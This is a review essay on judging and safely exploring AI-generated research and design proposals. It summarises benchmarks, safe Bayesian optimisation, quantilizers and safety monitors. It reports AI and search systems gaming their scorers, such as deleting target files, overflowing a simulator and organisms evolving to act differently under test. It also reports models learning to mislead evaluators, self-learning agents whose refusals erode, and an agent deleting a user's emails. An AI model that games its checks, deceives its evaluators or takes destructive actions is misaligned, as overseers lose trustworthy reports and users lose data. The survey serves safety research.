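*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of AI safety proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear gap in quality. Other researchers' scores matched those choices 77% of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and the other models' results were statistically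 indistinguishable from chance.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own preferences at only −0.22 to 0.12. The models could apparently detect a kind of novelty that the researchers valued, but it had almost no effect on their own preferences. The researchers' preference for novelty needn't contradict the medical-school result, where scores also rose with novelty at first. Proposals from a single AI system may never be novel enough to make experts hostile.

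The filtering that made TASTE reliable unfortunately also removes proposals that experts disagree about, which are likely to include unconventional ones. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came mainly from one researcher misreading the proposal, which talking can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and these usually take an experiment to resolve.

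### Judging by what happens later

One way to avoid opinions is to wait and see what a field does. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a language model propose ideas from literature published before June 2023 and compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. Each paper $p$ has an impact score

$$h(p) = 0.6\,c(p) + 0.4\,v(p),$$

where $c$ is its number of citations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest score of any paper that closely matches it, or zero if none does. Matching a conference paper with $c = 0.5$ would earn 0.7.

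Ideas from a system that first retrieved related papers averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the same model without retrieval. An AI judge rated the overall quality of the two sets about the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower on later impact (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

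That conclusion may be right, but the method itself produces part of the correlation. An idea scores only if it resembles what the field did next, so a very unusual idea will tend to score zero however good it is. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias". The model's training data also ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may have included some of the papers the model seemed to anticipate. The 30-month window may also be too short. Nesvisky (2016) summarises research by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan in which highly novel papers had less impact than others early on and more later.

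*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies a similar comparison to more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of computer science. Its explicit reference distribution is the set of 2026 papers that cite work in the collection the AI agents had searched. The agents' proposals matched those papers much less closely than the papers match one another, mostly because the agents found the right directions but not the concrete approaches. Priced Guidance found much the same when GPT-6 Astra submitted eight ideas at once.

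*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores actual results instead. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended AI research problems, with 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip for each attempt. The human or model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI system wrote all the code, without being told whether it was working for a human or a model. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

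The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). To prevent reward hacking, the researchers never saw their scores on the final test data, and an AI auditor searched every run for cheating. It found none in the official submissions of the leading models.

The best model beats experts in TasteVal but trails them in TASTE. Both the models and the tasks differ between the two. In TasteVal a model can try something, see that it failed and change its approach, while in TASTE it has to predict what researchers will prefer from a page of text. If that explains the gap, strong models should be more useful for running quick trials of strange proposals than for judging them from a written description. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast feedback and a reliable score, which many proposals lack.

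### Screening a thousand proposals

If 10 of 1,000 proposals are good, a test that passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones will pass 8 good proposals and about 50 bad ones. Only 14% of the proposals that pass will be good. The table shows the effect of adding a second test with the same accuracy.

| Proposals | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 10 | 990 | 1% |
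| Passed by the first test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Passed by two independent tests | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Passed by two tests, when half the bad proposals that fooled the first also fool the second | 6.4 | 24.8 | 21% |
| Passed by two tests that always agree | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

Two language models could easily be in one of the last two rows, because Iyengar found that AI judges often accept the same wrong answers.

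A shared bias against the unfamiliar is worse, because it doesn't show up in these figures. Suppose eight of the ten good proposals look familiar and two don't, and each test passes all the familiar ones and rejects the other two. Each test still passes 80% of good proposals. If their mistakes about bad proposals are independent, 76% of the proposals that pass both tests are good, which looks better than the 72% in the table. But both tests reject the two unfamiliar proposals, which were the reason for the search. This doesn't show in overall accuracy, so anyone testing a judge should measure its accuracy on unfamiliar proposals separately.

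Proposals on which judges disagree are a good place to look for good ones that were wrongly rejected. With two independent tests, 3.6 of the 10 good proposals fail at least one, and 3.2 of those pass the other. About 97 proposals are disputed in total, so roughly one in 30 of them is good, compared with one in 100 at the start. That rate is excellent if a trial takes an hour of computing, but poor if it costs as much as a bridge. However, judges who share a blind spot will both reject the same good proposal, so they won't disagree about it. The second judge should therefore be of a different kind from the first, such as a simulation alongside an engineer, or a specialist from a neighbouring field.

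### How to test an exploration incentive

Suppose the footbridge firm has added a novelty reward to its design system and wants to know whether it helps. A sound evaluation would go as follows:

1. Name the reference distribution in advance, whether it is the output of the firm's generator, the firm's records or bridge engineering as a whole. Before the firm calls a design new to bridge engineering, someone should search for an earlier source on the assumption that there is one.
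2. Score novelty and quality separately, so that a rise in one can't hide a fall in the other.
3. Compare the system with plain repeated sampling at the same total cost, including any training and testing.
4. Run the same system with the novelty reward set to zero and everything else unchanged.
5. Hide the source of each design from the judges, and put all the designs in the same format. This prevents favouritism towards people or machines. It can't hide the novelty itself, and the medical-school evaluators marked down novel proposals without knowing who had written them.
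6. Reserve some trials for designs that the judges dispute, and a few for designs picked at random from those they rejected, provided the trials are safe to run.
7. Record what the judges predicted and follow the designs until the results are in. The firm can then find out which judges were right about unfamiliar designs and rely on them more.

Such evaluations are rare because they are expensive. If a novelty reward doubled the share of good proposals from 1% to 2%, the firm would need to try out about 2,300 proposals from each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out an idea, or about $2,660 for an average idea. At that price, trying out all 4,600 proposals would cost about $12 million.

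Screening first makes the comparison much cheaper. After one test like the one above, the shares would be about 14% and 25%, and roughly 210 trials of each version would be enough, for a total of about $1.1 million. But this assumes that the screen is equally accurate for both sets of proposals. If it marks down unfamiliar designs, it will reject more of the good ones from the version with the novelty reward, and the firm may conclude that a useful reward had no effect. Cutting the trials of rejected designs to save money would be unwise, because they are the only direct check for this error.

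## Whether the search for unfamiliar proposals can be made safe

The footbridge firm can test rejected designs safely only if someone can tell in advance that a failure won't hurt anyone. This is hardest to tell for the designs a novelty reward favours, because they have the fewest precedents. A better bridge can earn back the money wasted on a mediocre one, but nothing can make up for a collapse with people on it.

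### Why a safety check can expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that open-ended AI systems need safety measures before deployment. They reason from what makes a system open-ended, which is that its outputs keep getting harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. Someone who approves the system today is like that observer, because the approval is based on the outputs so far and later outputs will differ from them.

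Let $h(A_s)$ be the harm from the output at time $s$, and let $M_t$ be what the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is $R_t(A_s) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_s) \mid M_t]$. A safety certificate issued at time $t$ with an accepted risk of $\epsilon$ fails if, for some later times $s$ and $u$ with $s < u$,

$$R_t(A_s) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_u),$$

which means that one output is acceptably safe but a later output of the same system isn't. If engineers approve the firm's generator after checking 500 beams, the next beam is probably fine too. Once the generator has moved on to folded shells, the approval says little about what it produces.

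This doesn't show that the later outputs will be dangerous. A system that composed chess problems forever could be open-ended and harmless, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel condition about human values doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The formula also describes a less serious problem than the one that motivates it. Both risks depend on $M_t$, so the engineers would already expect the later design to be too risky and could prepare for it. It would be worse if they knew too little about the later design and therefore estimated that it was safe.

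There is some evidence that the results of a safety check can stop holding as an agent learns. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that learn from their own work. One of them, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and summarised the strategies it had used. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this work to 54.4% with the summaries in its context, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another experiment, two models trained for 200 steps on tasks they had set themselves, and their share of safe responses to harmful requests drifted downwards. The coding agent's summaries came from routine work, so a system can drift away from the behaviour that someone checked even without a novelty reward.

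### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result for worlds where some mistakes are irreversible. Their theorem covers asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, these agents eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. An agent in a trap can therefore still count as optimal if it does its best there.

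The theorem also assumes that the agent's real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some point on, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to be that restricted.

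An agent that has to be optimal in every computable world must keep testing risky actions, such as jumping from a great height to see whether it can fly. However many times it has tried an action, there is a computable world, consistent with everything it has seen, in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever, so it can't stop trying. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

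The guarantee dooms the agent, and most designers don't need it. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its expected reward, given its beliefs, and at some point stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a prior probability of one half of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should try it. After a failure at step 100, the probability that the action will never give a reward is about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to take the 0.5.

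The theorem rules out safe exploration for agents that never stop testing remote possibilities, but not for agents that eventually stop exploring. UCB1 never permanently stops trying any option, so it is among the agents ruled out. A single lethal option would destroy it during its first pass through the options.

### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. It needs outside information, and an obvious source is a person who already knows the area.

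Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by deferring to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to defer. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be especially good, and Mentee did better than its mentor in a simple test environment.

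These guarantees depend heavily on assumptions about the mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that has to avoid catastrophe in every round, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances in each round. With a 99.9% chance per round, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the algorithm could have learned in a world without catastrophes.

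The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learns carries over to similar situations. Over time, its average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking for help both shrink towards zero. But if $n$ numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks only about as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1 and about 4 million times as many when $n$ is 10. A bridge design has far more than ten relevant features, so the result shows that safe learning is possible in principle but does not make it practical for the firm.

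It also measures success against the mentor, an engineer who may never have built a folded shell. An agent that leaves unfamiliar choices to the engineer will mostly get the engineer's usual choices. Having the engineer veto dangerous designs would leave more room for novelty, but Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may fail to recognise the danger when a machine suggests a very dangerous sequence of actions, even one the person might never take because it is complicated and strange.

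### Proposing and acting

The agents in these theorems act at every step, whereas a system that only proposes designs hurts no one by drawing a bridge that would collapse. The firm can therefore partly avoid the problem in the trap theorem if it lets the generator explore freely on paper and is cautious about what it builds. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that open-ended systems become more dangerous when they act immediately in an environment.

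They describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, which suggests borrowing methods from research on safe exploration. They would also have people guide the search, which is harder than guiding an ordinary agent because an open-ended system is unpredictable by design and often has no well-defined objective for people to modify. The person watching it can't read everything it produces, so the system would have to flag surprising and important outputs.

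Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who can set incentives but can't dictate products. They look to biology for evidence on how well this works. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape what an open-ended process has made. But when Australians released cane toads to solve a problem, the toads had no effect on it and caused an ecological disaster. The paper offers "few confident recommendations", which seems right given such mixed evidence.

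Proposing is also hard to separate from acting, because proposals have to be tested and a test may itself be an action. Running a program can delete files, and loading a full-size bridge can make it collapse. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest measuring whether a search can find good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. In the simplest version of this test, novelty search would have to discover as many ways of moving as possible without ever trying a robot that crashes into a wall. Some proposals, such as a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, are hazardous as soon as someone else can read them.

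A proposal can also do harm by persuading its judge. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can learn to mislead evaluators with convincing but incorrect answers. A system that hasn't learned this can still mislead evaluators if it produces enough proposals. If one dangerous proposal in 1,000 happens to come with an argument that the engineer can't fault, a search that produces 10,000 dangerous proposals will include about ten with such arguments. If the search forwards only its most convincing proposals, the engineer will see those ten and few of the others.

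Large searches also turn up outputs that a normal safety test would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that most evaluations sample only one or a few answers to each request, and that repeated sampling gets unsafe answers from models that seemed safe. Suppose one output in 100,000 is dangerous. Ten samples will almost certainly all be safe, but a search that draws 30,000 has a 26% chance of producing at least one dangerous output. If a novelty reward made such outputs 100 times as likely, the same search would produce about 30. A safety test should therefore use the same novelty reward as the real search and draw enough samples to estimate how often dangerous outputs occur.

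### Flaws that a search finds in its evaluator

The firm's caution about building also relies on the scorer, which the search may learn to exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, many of which describe this kind of exploitation. One algorithm, GenProg, repairs faulty software by evolving programs that pass more tests. Given a broken sorting program, it evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs earned a high score for matching target outputs stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scorer then gave full marks to it and all the others.

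In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the task to be difficult, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator recorded it as zero. The scorer therefore rated the landing as gentle, although it would have killed a real pilot. The firm should worry most about this kind of error, because it can give the worst possible design a nearly perfect score.

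The collection can't show how common such exploits are, since Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. It does show that selecting for a high score can produce them without any reward for novelty. The model that learned to submit a placeholder instead of a research idea had no novelty reward either. In a related failure in 2026, an agent working on an ordinary task began deleting a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation.

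It is an open question whether a novelty reward makes exploits more likely. Pure novelty search does not reward high scores, so it does not encourage a system to keep returning to an exploit it has found. But it does favor unusual inputs, which the scorer's designers are least likely to have checked. The riskiest arrangement is probably the common one of searching widely and then keeping whatever scores highest.

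### Admitting only what looks safe at worst

Safe Bayesian optimisation addresses the firm's problem directly by trying to avoid testing any option that falls below a set threshold. Like ordinary Bayesian optimisation, it looks for the best option by fitting a statistical model that gives every untested option an estimate and a measure of uncertainty. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), researchers have used it to tune controllers, robots and deep brain stimulation.

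Suppose the firm tests a design only if its estimated score minus two standard deviations is above a threshold of 0.5. The optimistic score in the table instead adds two standard deviations to the estimate, and the last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Design | Estimate | Standard deviation | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score | Chance that the true score is above 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
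| Familiar | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | over 99.99% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 91% |

The familiar design passes and the unfamiliar one fails, even though its estimate is higher. An optimistic rule like UCB1 would test the unfamiliar design first. Both rules calculate the same margin, but uncertainty counts in a design's favor under UCB1 and against it under the cautious rule.

The pessimistic rule rejects a design that would probably have been safe, and the firm may miss a breakthrough as a result. But if the firm tested ten such designs, each with an independent 91% chance of being safe, there would be a 62% chance that at least one was unsafe.

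The main algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced. It starts from a few options that people already know to be safe and expands outwards. Let $\ell(x)$ be the pessimistic score of a safe option $x$, and let $L$ be the most that the true score can change per unit of distance. SafeOpt then admits another option $x'$ if

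$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two options and $h$ is the threshold. If a beam has a pessimistic score of 0.6 and $L$ is 0.2, every design within half a unit of the beam is safe to test. Tests near the edge of this region can then extend it.

SafeOpt can therefore reach quite unusual designs, but only through a chain of safe ones. If every route from the beam to the folded shell passes through designs that score 0.4, the algorithm will never test the shell, even if it would score 0.9. Lehman and Stanley's stepping stones to good designs often look bad themselves, and SafeOpt rules out any that score below the threshold. Sui and colleagues accept this limit and promise only that SafeOpt will find a nearly optimal design among those it can reach safely.

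One experiment compared SafeOpt with an optimistic rule for recommending films to a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*. The safety threshold was the average rating in the data. SafeOpt's first recommendations were mostly similar to *Return of the Jedi*, and the user had rated all of them above the threshold. The optimistic rule recommended more varied films, and the user had rated the fourth one below the threshold. The optimistic rule also quickly broke the safety limit in data on electrical stimulation of injured rats' spinal cords, where a bad setting can be painful.

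The safety guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) explains that SafeOpt needs a numerical limit on how complicated the unknown function is, which nobody can currently ensure in practice. In experiments, using an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. A newer variant needs only the limit $L$ on how fast the score can change, which is easier to interpret. But the firm would have to estimate $L$ too, and a design may be unconventional because a small change in its shape greatly changes how it behaves.

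*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) makes the opposite tradeoff by using the optimistic score to decide which options count as safe. This lets the search jump between separate safe regions, so it could reach the folded shell directly. But by the paper's formula, the optimistic rule is valid only when the required probability of safety is below 50%. That might be acceptable for a simulated robot, but not for building a bridge.

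### Sampling from a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits the search by probability instead of distance. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the designs the firm's engineers would normally produce. It ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1% of the designs the engineers would have produced.

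If the trusted distribution $\gamma$ gives a design the probability $\gamma(a)$, the quantilizer's probability for it is at most $\gamma(a)/q$, because the selection can't do more than concentrate all the probability in the top fraction. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution if $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times if $q = 0.01$. The bound holds even if the scorer has unknown flaws.

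Suppose one in 100,000 of the engineers' designs contains a dangerous flaw that also earns a perfect score, as Feldt's overflow did. A search that draws a million designs from this distribution and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly return a flawed design. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning one.

The same limit applies to good designs. If the engineers would draw a folded shell once in 1,000 designs, the quantilizer will pick it at most 10% of the time, however good it is. If they would draw it once in a million, the limit is one in 10,000. The firm could lower $q$ to one in a million to give the shell a real chance of being picked, but the cap on harm would then be a million times the trusted level, which is no protection. MIRI therefore expects quantilizers to reduce both the benefits and the risks of unconventional strategies.

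The method also needs a distribution that people can trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents it as an advantage that people can trust a distribution without trusting each action in it, but asks where such distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected harm. *when to use quantilization* gives a partial answer. People may leave some failures out of the score, but they should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The remaining failures would then be rare under the trusted distribution, and multiplying their small expected harm by 10 or 100 might still be acceptable.

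Repeated use weakens a quantilizer's protection. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses each of ten steps separately, it can make a ten-step plan up to 10 billion times as likely as the trusted distribution does. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the method once to a complete plan makes any plan at most 10 times as likely, so the method suits a system that submits finished proposals better than one that chooses each action separately.

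The trade-off between speed, novelty and safety isn't as strict as Sheth and colleagues suggest. They claim that the three form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. SafeOpt and quantilizers do give up novelty for safety, but a faster and more accurate bridge simulator would improve speed and safety without narrowing the search.

### Staged trials and renewed review

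Staged trials can recover some of the novelty lost under a pessimistic rule. The firm could simulate the shell, load a scale model, build a full-size version closed to the public and only then let people cross. Each stage limits the harm from a failure and reduces the uncertainty before the next one. In the earlier example, the unfamiliar design missed the threshold because its standard deviation was 0.3. If the simulation and the scale model bring that below 0.2 without changing the estimate of 0.9, the design clears the threshold and the firm can build it.

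Early stages can mislead because a simulation may have a flaw like the one in Feldt's. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term accidents to come from proposals that work in simulation but fail in the world. They suggest developing candidates in a rough simulator and then checking them in a separate, more detailed one. An exploit that depends on a programming error in the first simulator will probably fail in the second if different people wrote the two simulators.

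A good record in trials also gives only limited assurance. If 300 independent trials pass without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Both figures apply only to designs like those in the trials, so 3,000 successful beams are very little evidence about the first shell. Sheth and colleagues propose novelty budgets, which limit how much may change from one output to the next. The firm could schedule its reviews in a similar way, holding a new one whenever designs have moved a set distance from those the engineers last examined.

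Repeating the same test isn't enough, as an anecdote from Lehman and colleagues shows. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to do them only some of the time, so many still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and removing fast replicators as they appeared. The firm's equivalent would be sensors on the finished bridges and the authority to close one.

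People can't do all of this reviewing. FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. At one minute per candidate, a person would need more than eight working years to review them all. Sheth and colleagues suggest automatic monitors that use little compute and pass doubtful cases to more careful reviewers. If the monitors flagged 1% of the candidates, one person could review those in about a month.

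The monitors will have blind spots too, and an exploration incentive could help find them. Before relying on a monitor, the firm could run a second search in a closed simulation and reward that search for every new kind of dangerous design the monitor accepts.
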